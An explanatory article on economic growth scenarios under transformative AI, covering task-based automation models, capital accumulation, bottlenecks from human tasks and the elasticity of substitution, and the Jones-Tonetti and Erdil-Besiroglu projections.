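# Economic growth scenarios if transformative AI arrives: how the models work and what they project

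## What a conditional growth scenario is

Economic growth scenarios for transformative AI are calculations of how fast an economy would grow if artificial intelligence took over much of the work that people now do. "Transformative" here means a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Economists and AI researchers have produced many such calculations since 2023, with results ranging from a few tenths of a percentage point of extra yearly growth to a world economy that doubles in less than three years. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, attributes much of this range to different assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how quickly firms adopt it, how much the remaining work limits output, and whether AI speeds up invention. A growth figure from one of these models is hard to interpret without knowing its assumptions.

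### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecaster states what she expects to happen. Every quarter the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia collects forecasts for the US economy, mostly from banks, consultancies and universities. The 32 panelists in its *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) expected growth of between 2.1 and 2.4 percent a year from 2026 to 2029. They also assigned probabilities to 11 ranges of growth for each year, and put the risk that the economy would shrink in the third quarter of 2026 at 13.3 percent. Such forecasts can turn out to be wrong. The panelists expected growth at an annual rate of 2.5 percent in that quarter, but the government's second estimate was 4.3 percent, as charted in Chinn (2026), *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*.

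A conditional scenario works out what follows if stated assumptions hold, without claiming how likely they are. Each year the Federal Reserve Board (2026) calculates how a hypothetical severe recession would affect large banks. In the 2026 version, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent. The Philadelphia panel expected unemployment to stay between 4.2 and 4.3 percent. This does not contradict the Board's scenario, which the Board says is not a forecast but a way to test whether banks could keep lending in such a recession.

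Official projections often combine a condition with a forecast. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that the US economy will grow by 2.2 percent in 2026 and by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036, assuming current law stays in place. Congress may well change the law, but these are the growth rates the office expects if it doesn't.

Most AI growth scenarios, like stress tests, come without probabilities. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, says that its scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them". The main survey of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), also gives no odds. But authors sometimes mix scenarios with forecasts. In their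 essay on AI and growth, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas say that they are making no forecast, but in the same paragraph they call growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely, which seems to be a forecast.

A critic of a conditional scenario has to show either that its assumptions are implausible or that its result does not follow from them. If a model assumes that AI will do half of all office work by 2030 and AI actually does a tenth, slow growth that year would not refute the model.

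### Output, capital, labor and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for price changes, and "growth" in these models means growth in real GDP.

The usual baseline is growth of 2 percent a year. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that US growth has stayed near that rate for 150 years. A chart in the Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) shows average US income per person staying close to a 2 percent trend line since 1870, except for large but temporary departures during the Great Depression and the Second World War. That record is for income per person, but many models also use 2 percent for total GDP, which is a slightly different claim. Korinek and colleagues, for instance, add 1.67 percent growth in output per worker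 to 0.33 percent growth in the labor force. They call the result the path without AI and measure all of AI's effects against it. The government's own baseline would be less suitable because the Congressional Budget Office already counts the spread of generative AI among its reasons for faster productivity growth.

A single quarter's growth is a poor guide to the trend. The 4.3 percent figure for the third quarter of 2026 is an annual rate, which means the economy grew by about 1.1 percent in three months and would grow by 4.3 percent if it kept up that pace for a year. In the same post, Chinn cites an early estimate of 2.9 percent for the following quarter.

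Capital is the stock of things that people have made to make other things, such as buildings, machines, vehicles, software, and now the chips and data centers that run AI. An economy can turn part of its output into more capital but not into more workers, and much of growth theory depends on this difference.

The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, usually put at about 60 percent in the United States. The rest goes to the owners of capital. The economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out in 1957 that the labor share and the growth rate of output per person both stay roughly constant over long periods. Trammell and Korinek treat these "Kaldor facts" as the pattern that AI might break. They also note that steady growth is historically unusual, since world growth sped up with the Industrial Revolution.

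Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labor and more capital do not explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that output in American private business outside farming grew by 2.6 percent in 2025, while labor input grew by 1.1 percent and capital input by 2.7 percent. Weighting labor at roughly 60 percent and capital at roughly 40 percent, based on their shares of income, gives combined input growth of about 1.7 percent. TFP therefore grew by 0.8 percent, allowing for rounding. That remainder includes the effects of better technology and better management, as well as any errors in the other figures.

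### The chain from capability to output

Most of the models share one chain of cause and effect. AI becomes able to do more kinds of work, and firms use it to take over tasks from workers or help workers finish them faster. The economy then produces more with the people it has. Some of the extra output goes into research and new capital, including chips. Both can make AI cheaper or more capable, which restarts the chain.

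The models differ largely in which of these links they include. Trammell and Korinek distinguish automating production, where machines can build more machines, from automating research, where machines can design better ones. The 2025 GATE model links spending on chips to automation and GDP. Korinek and colleagues leave out the link from research back to AI's own abilities. The model's user sets how fast AI improves, and extra research does not change that rate. They say this omission probably makes their estimate of what AI adds through innovation too low.

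A user has to supply several inputs before any such model produces a number. One is the year in which AI reaches some level of ability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can perform every task humans can, but definitions vary. Trammell and Korinek count only cognitive tasks, so a date for AGI in their sense doesn't specify when robots will be able to lay bricks. The user must also state how much work AI can do. The models treat the economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and weight each by what people spend on it. The last two inputs are adoption, which is the fraction of that work on which firms actually use AI, and the productivity gain on each task where they do.

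These last three inputs multiply. Suppose that AI can do work that makes up 20 percent of the economy's costs, that firms use it for 40 percent of that work, and that it cuts costs by 30 percent where they use it. The saving is 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.30, or 2.4 percent of all costs, and the economy can produce about 2.4 percent more with the same labor and capital. If each input doubles, the saving is 19.2 percent, eight times as large. This helps explain much of the difference between careful people's figures. Timing then sets the yearly rate. A gain of 2.4 percent adds 0.8 points a year to growth if it arrives over three years, and 0.2 points if it takes twelve.

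The multiplication is a first approximation, and it becomes less accurate as the gains grow. A bottleneck is a task or input that stays scarce and limits output however abundant everything else becomes. A hospital that reads scans in a second can treat few extra patients if it has no more nurses. So the user must also specify how easy it is to substitute plentiful work for scarce work, and how quickly the supply of capital can expand. Jones thinks faster growth is distinctly possible once machines can do everything people do, but still expects such "weak links" to slow it.

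### Levels and growth rates

It is easy to underestimate how much a yearly growth rate adds up to over time. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. If income multiplies by a factor F over T years, the yearly growth rate is F^(1/T) − 1. Doubling in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise requires 16.6 percent.

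| Growth per year | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 times | 1.8 times | 35 |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times | 15 |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times | 7.3 |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times | 4.5 |
| 30% | 51 times | about 2,600 times | 2.6 |

The last row shows the threshold for "explosive growth" in world output that Davidson (2021) set in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* At the historical growth rate of 2 percent, a tenfold rise takes 116 years.

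Moll and Imas also stress that a slow start means growth must be faster later. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five of the 15 years, doubling by the end requires 6.1 percent in each of the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise requires nearly 25 percent. Their exercise is a useful check on careless growth claims, because few people who say "10 percent growth" have pictured an economy four times its present size in 15 years. It cannot show that such an economy is impossible, and Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory contains no ceiling on the growth rate.

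The distinction also affects how one interprets a burst of fast growth. If AI made the economy permanently 10 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, and firms took five years to adopt it, growth would run at about 4 percent instead of 2 during those years. In the sixth year, growth would return to 2 percent, but the economy would remain 10 percent larger than without AI. Economists call this a level effect. In year three, growth would be twice its normal rate, and an observer could not tell from that alone whether it would last.

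Growth stays high only if new gains keep arriving, which is why feedback through investment and research matters so much. Even more research may not be enough, because under semi-endogenous growth theory, which Korinek and colleagues adopt, each further proportional gain in knowledge takes more research than the one before. A one-time increase in research effort therefore also ends up as a level effect, spread over decades. A scenario with a short horizon doesn't show whether high growth lasts. The most extreme of the Anthropic Institute scenarios reaches growth of 15 percent a year in 2030, the last year it calculates.

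Many of the papers state growth in logarithms. Log growth is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new level to the old one. For small changes it is almost the same as the ordinary percentage, so 2 percent growth is 1.98 percent in logs. The difference is larger for large changes. Growth of 30 percent is 26 percent in logs, and a doubling is 69 percent. Logs are convenient because they add up over time. A doubling over 15 years is 4.6 percent a year in logs, and 15 times 4.6 is 69. In ordinary percentages it is 4.7 percent a year, which adds up to 71 percent rather than 100 because the sum leaves out compounding. A log gap of 0.28 between two GDP paths means that one is 32 percent above the other, and a log saving of 0.80 on a task means that its cost falls by 55 percent.

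### Where the scenarios came from

An earlier version of Trammell and Korinek's survey, *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, dates economists' interest in the subject to at least 1960, when Herbert Simon predicted that AI would soon replace all human labor. The modeling tools came later and had a more modest purpose, which was to study automation in general, including industrial robots. In 1998, Joseph Zeira described production as a set of tasks that machines could take over one at a time. In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane sorted occupations by their tasks. From 2018, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo worked out how automation removes tasks from labor while new tasks emerge.

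For years, work on an AI-driven takeoff developed separately from standard economics. Trammell and Korinek observe that most of the models of a technological "singularity" covered in a 2013 overview made no attempt to fit AI into standard economics. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made that connection in a 2019 chapter on automating the production of both goods and ideas. In 2021, Davidson posed the forecasting question of how likely explosive growth was by 2100.

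Scenario work of this kind grew rapidly in 2023. Banks and consultancies published estimates of how much generative AI might add to productivity, Anton Korinek published scenarios for the arrival of AGI, and Davidson modeled an AI takeoff driven by computing power. Some later estimates were much lower, notably Acemoglu's in 2025. By 2026 the subject had entered the mainstream. The *Annual Review of Economics* had published Trammell and Korinek's survey, and Korinek and colleagues had put their model online, where visitors can try their own assumptions.

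## How machines that replace labor can raise the growth rate

Most theories of economic growth build on a model that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan published separately in 1956. It reduces the economy to workers, capital and technology, and explains why investment alone cannot keep an economy growing. That conclusion changes if machines can do the work of people.

### The Solow model

In its simplest form, output Y depends on the capital stock K, the number of workers L and the level of technology A, which is TFP:

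Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

The exponent α equals capital's share of income, about 0.4 in the United States. If the economy doubles its capital while the workforce stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 32 percent, so each dollar of capital yields about a third less output than before. Economists call this diminishing returns. For example, a carpenter with a second workshop can't build twice as many tables.

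Every year the economy invests a fraction s of its output Y and loses a fraction δ of its capital K to wear and obsolescence, so capital grows at the rate s × Y/K − δ. With a saving rate of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, capital grows only while each dollar of it yields more than 20 cents of output a year. If the workforce and technology stay fixed, adding capital lowers that yield, and growth eventually stops. Raising the saving rate from 25 to 35 percent speeds up growth only until the economy is about 25 percent richer.

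Better technology raises the yield again and makes further investment worthwhile. If TFP grows by 1.2 percent a year and the workforce is constant, output eventually grows by 1.2 / (1 − 0.4), or 2 percent. The extra 0.8 points come from capital added as the economy grows, which would not be worth adding without the better technology.

### Letting machines do more of the work

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença 2026), a technical note for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, models an economy in which machines do a fraction f of the tasks and people do the rest. Output is highest when machines are spread evenly over their tasks and workers evenly over theirs. The resulting formula for output has the same form as Solow's, with f as the exponent on capital. Automating more tasks raises that exponent, so returns to capital diminish more slowly.

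| Fraction of tasks machines do | Extra output from doubling capital | Long-run growth if TFP grows 1.2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 2% |
| 60% | 52% | 3% |
| 80% | 74% | 6% |
| 95% | 93% | 24% |
| 100% | 100% | keeps rising |

The last column can mislead because the economy may take a very long time to reach the long-run growth rates it shows. To grow by 24 percent a year while saving 25 percent of output, an economy needs each dollar of capital to produce $1.16 of output a year, compared with 28 cents at 2 percent growth. With TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year, closing half of that gap would take more than a century. Growth can accelerate quickly only if the machines produce a lot of output per dollar from the start.

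### Full automation

When machines do every task, the labor term disappears. Output becomes Y = q × K, where q is the yearly output of a dollar's worth of machines. Doubling the machines now doubles output, however many there already are. As long as the economy keeps saving the same fraction, it grows every year at the rate

growth = s × q − δ

even if technology never improves. Trammell and Korinek describe q as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

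Assume again that saving is 25 percent and depreciation is 5 percent. If a dollar of yearly output requires $3.50 of machines, q is 0.286 and growth is 0.25 × 0.286 − 0.05, or about 2 percent. If it requires one dollar of machines, q is 1 and growth is 20 percent, which doubles the economy in less than four years. If it requires five dollars, investment only replaces the machines that wear out, and growth is zero.

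An economy could automate all of its work and still grow by only 2 percent a year. Full automation brings fast growth only if the machines are cheap compared with what they produce. Replacing a worker with a robot adds the robot to the capital stock, so an automated economy that otherwise made the same things in the same way would start with less output per dollar of capital than before.

*The AI industrial explosion*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, has the most detailed estimate of how cheap the machines could be. It uses American data on what 398 industries buy from one another and how much equipment each needs. The central case assumes humanoid robots that cost $30,000 and do $260,000 worth of work a year (8,760 hours at $30 an hour). If factories ran at the capacity they could reach in an emergency and the economy reinvested everything, it would double in about a year. With moderate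 saving, doubling would take about two years. These estimates are upper limits on how fast an economy could grow once it had been rebuilt around machinery, metals and construction, which would itself take several years. The robots are also hypothetical. Current ones cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars and lack the necessary dexterity.

Saving matters as much as the cost of machines, because the formula multiplies the two. Latham-Proença notes that growth of 18 percent requires q to be 0.92 if the economy saves 25 percent and depreciation is 5 percent. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reached the same growth rate in 2024 with q at only 0.5 and depreciation at 10 percent, because households in their model save 56 percent. In a simulation by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania, the same technology produces annual growth of 11.7 percent when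 households save optimally and 2.2 percent when saving stays at 23 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). Saving rises in that model mainly because automation shifts income toward capital. Real households might respond differently, and Trammell and Korinek think that higher interest rates could push saving in either direction.

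*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes full automation as moving the bottleneck from workers to hardware. Firms can copy AI software almost instantly, but every copy needs chips, and physical work needs robots. Because hardware would be the scarcest essential input, its share of income would rise toward 100 percent.

### A growth explosion from ordinary numbers

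Moll and Imas have doubts about double-digit growth, but they describe a "souped-up Solow model", of the kind they teach to undergraduates, that produces a short growth explosion with innocuous-looking parameters. As machines replace workers in the model, diminishing returns weaken and labor stops limiting output.

An illustration using the numbers above (not theirs) shows how this happens. The economy saves 25 percent, capital depreciates by 5 percent and TFP grows by 1.2 percent. Machines do 40 percent of the work at first, and their share rises evenly to 70 percent over ten years. They are cheap enough that a dollar's worth would yield a dollar of output a year under full automation. Growth jumps from 2 percent to about 9 percent in the first year and passes 14 percent in the tenth, when the economy is nearly three times its original size. When automation then stops, growth halves to about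 7 percent the following year and drifts down toward 4 percent.

Most of the burst in growth comes from the switch from expensive workers to cheap machines. If a dollar's worth of machines would yield only 28.6 cents under full automation, and every other assumption stays the same, the same ten years of automation raise growth to only about 3.5 percent. A reader could easily miss this difference, because in the equations it looks like a harmless choice of units for measuring capital.

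### What holds across models

Trammell and Korinek's review compares many models of this kind. Their firmest result is that once machines replace labor closely enough in production, growth rises sharply and labor's share of income falls toward zero. "Closely enough" means that the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one input makes up for less of another, is above 1, so the machines need not be perfect replacements. If machines also become better at building machines, the growth rate keeps rising. In their example, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

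The result also doesn't depend on a sudden drop in the price of robots. In one of the models, robots never improve, but ordinary progress keeps raising wages until a robot costs less than the worker it replaces. If machines can do all work at some price, firms will eventually want to buy them, but this reasoning gives no way to predict whether that will happen in 2035 or 2150.

One exception is an economy where machines can build more machines but cannot easily replace people in making consumer goods. The stock of machines then explodes, while consumption grows only as fast as workers become more productive. In the borderline case, where the elasticity of substitution between machines and people in making those goods is exactly 1, consumption grows rapidly and workers keep a constant share of income.

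The models give different results for wages, because workers would get a shrinking share of a rapidly growing total. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the robots have the same mix of skills as the existing workforce, wages do not change once investment has caught up. If their skills differ, the total paid to existing workers rises, though some occupations lose. But wages can fall if better robots lead owners to shift capital away from the equipment that makes workers productive. Trammell and Korinek are also much less definite about whether automating research alone would produce lasting fast growth.

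Nearly all of these models are variants of the same basic design, so their agreement on growth is weaker evidence than it sounds. It still shows that fast growth under full automation doesn't depend on an unusual assumption in any one model.

### Increasing returns and nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, make the stronger argument that growth would accelerate. Doubling every factory and every worker should roughly double output. Ideas do not need doubling, because any number of factories can use the same one at once. If the larger economy also does more research, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns. Today, growth does not feed back into itself in this way because an economy cannot turn its extra output into extra people. AI workers would restore that feedback, because an economy could use its extra output to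 build more of them.

The loop has to overcome diminishing returns in both research and production. Using a US estimate of how quickly ideas become harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth still accelerates even if doubling all machines and AI workers raises output by only a little more than 60 percent. That leaves a wide margin for diminishing returns in production, though the estimate comes from an economy in which people do the research.

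They also consider a world with no technological progress, where output grows by 30 percent a year if a digital worker costs no more than about $15,000 and the economy saves 20 percent. They estimated that a digital worker would cost about that much, based on 2023 chip prices and AI software as efficient as the human brain. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. They expected hardware costs to halve every two and a half years, but they left out the cost of robots.

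Most of their paper goes through objections and judges how likely each is to block explosive growth.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Huge gains make lasting worldwide restraint difficult | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Current use is far below what is available | Unlikely |
| Automation proceeds slowly | The last tasks to go bring the largest gains | Unlikely |
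| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to deploy | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
| GDP statistics miss the growth | Past errors in GDP show little consistent bias | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | Cheap digital workers could be enough | Very unlikely |
| People want goods and services from other people | Such demand covers too little of the economy | Very unlikely |
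| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None turned labor into something investment can produce | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits output | The limits are too distant to matter this century | Very unlikely |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that, if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and they call odds below 20 percent unreasonably low. Even if each obstacle to such growth is unlikely, the chance that at least one holds can be substantial. They add that the obstacles probably occur together, since very capable AI would help overcome many of them, and that the models have never been tested at such growth rates. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes their review as useful as a thought experiment but limited in its method. That criticism applies most to the even odds, which are a judgment, not a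 model output.

### Land, energy and minerals

Even a fully automated economy cannot manufacture more land, sunlight or copper ore. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5 percent. If the share stays at 5 percent, capital's exponent in the production function is at most 0.95, so doubling the machines raises output by at most 93 percent instead of 100. This slows growth only gradually. In the example with 20 percent growth, and with no improvement in technology, a hundredfold increase in machines would reduce what a dollar's worth of machines produces from $1.00 to 79 cents, and growth would fall to about 15 percent.

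The economy also has a lot of room to expand. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and Trammell and Korinek put the ratio above five thousand. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. But explosive growth of 30 percent a year would raise output a hundredfold in less than 18 years, so land could become a serious constraint within two decades unless the economy used it more efficiently.

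Some shortages would come sooner. *The AI industrial explosion* estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much capital per ton over the first several doublings of the economy, as miners turn to poorer ores. That hardly affects the economy's growth rate. Oil is a bigger problem, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the reserves. The economy could switch to electricity from solar panels or nuclear plants, but that would slow growth.

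Construction time also limits growth. In an economy that doubles every ten months, a factory that takes two years to build ties up capital that could otherwise have more than doubled. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China's economy has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and peaked at about 15 percent, half the rate that counts as explosive.

How much scarce natural resources eventually limit growth depends on whether machines and know-how can replace them. The evidence Trammell and Korinek cite suggests such substitution is difficult within a few years and easier over longer periods. The share of income going to natural resources may have stayed low only because engineers kept finding ways to get more from each ton and acre. If substitution stays difficult, that share rises as machines multiply, and growth eventually slows to the pace of improvements in resource efficiency.

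## How tasks that stay with humans limit output

Once machines do everything else, tasks that only people can do become scarce. Latham-Proença's formula gives long-run growth of 24 percent a year when machines do 95 percent of tasks, but it assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is exactly 1, which makes this scarcity fairly mild. Most of the evidence suggests that σ is lower. If σ is below 1, the remaining human work caps output, however productive the machines become.

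### The task model

Economists usually describe such an economy with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Divide all work into many equally important tasks, and let x_i be the amount of task i that gets done. Output is then

Y = (average of x_i^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks)^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity σ is roughly the percentage by which firms increase their use of a task, relative to other tasks, when its relative price falls by 1 percent. At σ = 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like car bodies and sets of wheels, and output equals the amount of the scarcest task. At σ = 1, firms spend a constant fraction of their budget on each task, and enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other.

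At σ = 0.5, the formula becomes the harmonic mean, which also gives a driver's average speed over a trip. If a driver who travels at 60 miles an hour could cover half of the distance instantly, the trip would take half as long, so her average speed would double to 120. It couldn't rise any further unless she sped up on the other half.

### The ceiling on output

Suppose machines take over a share β of the tasks and do them for free, in unlimited amounts. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the terms for these tasks fall to zero and only the human tasks still count. If every worker stays in the same task, output rises by the factor

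(1−β)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Displaced workers can also move. The workforce that used to cover all tasks now covers only a fraction 1−β of them, so each remaining task gets 1/(1−β) times as much labor. That multiplies output by another 1/(1−β), whatever the value of σ, and the total factor is

(1−β)^(−1/(1−σ))

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the most detailed attempt to measure these limits, contains both expressions. At σ = 0.5, automating 30, 50 and 90 percent of tasks raises output to at most about 2, 4 and 100 times its original level if workers move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If they don't move, the factors are about 1.4, 2 and 10. Each cell below gives the factor without movement, then the factor with movement.

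| σ | 30% of tasks free | 50% of tasks free | 90% of tasks free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 / 1.6 | 1.2 / 2.4 | 1.8 / 18 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 / 1.7 | 1.3 / 2.7 | 2.7 / 27 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 / 2.0 | 2 / 4 | 10 / 100 |
| 0.75 | 2.9 / 4.2 | 8 / 16 | 1,000 / 10,000 |

These figures are too high because they treat machines as free, when real ones need chips, power and maintenance. They also assume that every worker can do every task equally well and can retrain at once, which exaggerates the gain from moving an accountant into nursing. But the formula holds fixed how productive people are at the remaining tasks, and an invention that made nurses twice as productive would raise the ceiling. Giving nurses more equipment would raise it too, but the formula leaves this out because it treats labor as the only scarce input.

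Whether displaced workers move to other jobs explains much of the difference between modest and dramatic estimates. The Conversable Economist describes an example from the published version of Jones's article in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, taken to be half of the economy's inputs. With σ = 0.2 and no movement of displaced workers to other jobs, GDP rises by only 19 percent. In a similar calculation, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, assume that cognitive work worth a third of GDP becomes free, and get a gain of a little under 20 percent. If the displaced office workers, who are half of the workforce in that example, could move into the remaining jobs and do them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48 percent, even with no new capital.

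Free software would raise output much less, because software accounts for only about 2 percent of GDP. An unlimited free supply would make the economy 2 percent larger at σ = 0.5 and less than 1 percent larger at σ = 0.3.

### From a ceiling to a growth rate

The growth rate that a ceiling implies depends on how many years the economy takes to reach it. Automating half of all tasks at σ = 0.5 raises output fourfold. If that takes ten years, and the economy would grow 2 percent a year without AI, growth averages 17 percent a year. The average is 9.3 percent over 20 years and 5.6 percent over 40. In each case the gain is a one-time increase in the level of output, so growth returns to 2 percent once automation stops.

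Growth would accelerate as automation progressed. Automating the first half of tasks multiplies output by 4, and going from 50 to 90 percent multiplies it by another 25. If automation advanced by five percentage points of tasks a year, output would rise by 11 percent in the first year and more than double in the year automation went from 85 to 90 percent. Jones makes the same point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, where growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

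### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time. Musicians' wages still have to keep up with wages in jobs where productivity is rising, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Spending shifts toward sectors where productivity is hard to raise, and overall growth slows toward the rate at which those sectors improve.

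The same effect that caps output also shrinks the share of spending that goes to machine tasks. Suppose σ is 0.5, machines and people each do half of the tasks, and workers stay in their current tasks. If machine output then rises tenfold, the economy grows by 82 percent, and machine tasks become so cheap that their share of spending falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. Another tenfold rise adds only 9 percent to the economy because machine tasks are now a small part of spending.

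Something like this has already happened with computers. Jones and Tonetti report that chips now hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Computer owners' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, because computing became cheaper faster than firms found new uses for it.

### What the evidence shows about σ

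No one has measured σ for the whole economy directly. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3, mainly because of studies of how easily capital in general replaces labor in general. Among the studies they cite, Gechert and colleagues argue for an average elasticity of 0.3 in a meta-analysis, Young estimates 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7.

These studies measure a slightly broader elasticity than σ. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them in tasks that machines already do, and also give them some tasks that people used to do. The estimates include both responses, but σ covers only the first. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as upper limits, so 0.3 is a reasonable choice for σ, though it may be too high.

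Even within the range from 0.3 to 0.7, the ceiling on output depends heavily on σ. With 90 percent of tasks free and workers able to move, the ceiling is 27 times current output at σ = 0.3 and more than 2,000 times at σ = 0.7. The GATE model also uses a value for σ, so its GDP figures are subject to the same uncertainty. Estimates of σ come from ordinary changes in prices and wages, and nobody has observed an economy in which half of all tasks became almost free. Firms in such an economy might reorganize production to use far more of the cheap tasks, which would make σ higher than current estimates suggest.

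### Automation since 1950

The 2019 chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones had already set out the main theoretical result. Tasks that are hard to improve can hold growth down even when AI does nearly everything else, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. The three economists also asked how automation could have continued for so long without changing the growth rate or capital's share of income.

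The ceiling formula suggests that if machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, and workers move to the rest, labor productivity grows by x/(1−σ) a year. Growth is therefore steady, and it accelerates only if x rises or if people or machines start improving faster.

To measure how much work machines have taken over, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in several American industries, excluding any that people could not in principle do, and estimate how far each had been automated in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They therefore took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3, this alone would raise labor productivity by 2.4 percent a year. The actual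 increase, adjusted for labor's share of income, was 2.3 percent a year.

That implies people barely improved at their tasks, apart from what they gained from more education, which the official data count separately. Jones and Tonetti suspect that a college graduate today would not be much better than one in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

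They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no more tasks. At least 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Spending on the automated third of tasks would have shrunk to almost nothing as those tasks became cheaper, so further improvement in them would hardly have mattered.

The weak point is the use of ChatGPT to estimate the pace of automation, which the two economists call "heroic". If the true pace was half the estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the main finding largely disappears. The choice of σ matters less here, since at σ = 0.1 the economy would still have lost at least 57 percent of its TFP growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around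 half of past economic growth to automation.

### Simulating the next decades

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of the economy's output pays for new ideas, which improve the machines and so speed up automation. They call this loop a flywheel.

The model has a slower and a faster version. In the slower version, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have historically. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would be if growth had stayed constant. In the faster version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before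 2060, so the model stops being usable some time before then.

In each version, machines may eventually do every task, people may keep 3 percent of tasks forever, or the human share may shrink toward zero without reaching it. In the slower version, these three paths look the same for about 75 years, so projecting growth before 2100 does not require knowing which is right. After that, growth explodes under full automation, and all income goes to capital. If people keep 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve, and nearly all income goes to workers.

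They measure the strength of the flywheel with a number Φ. In the ending where the human share shrinks toward zero, growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, income per person eventually grows at the rate

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, assumed to be 1 percent a year. In the faster version Φ is 2.06, and it still takes about 40 years to automate away most of the weak links. In the slower version it is 0.95, which gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year. This surprised me less as a result than as a warning about long horizons, because the figure is very sensitive.

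At Φ = 0.90 long-run growth would be 9 percent, and at 0.98 it would be 49 percent. The slow start is a more robust result than the long-run growth rate.

The numbers have also changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti's main simulation showed a 19 percent gain by 2060, and they warned that the figures would change. By May, Jones's slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* showed growth in the faster version starting at 4.7 percent and rising to 13 percent.

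Jones expects weak links to last, partly because of past experience. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defense research agency, held a race for them in 2005. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because the job involves much more than reading scans. Jones still believes AI will change the world more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

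### Why AI may differ from earlier machines

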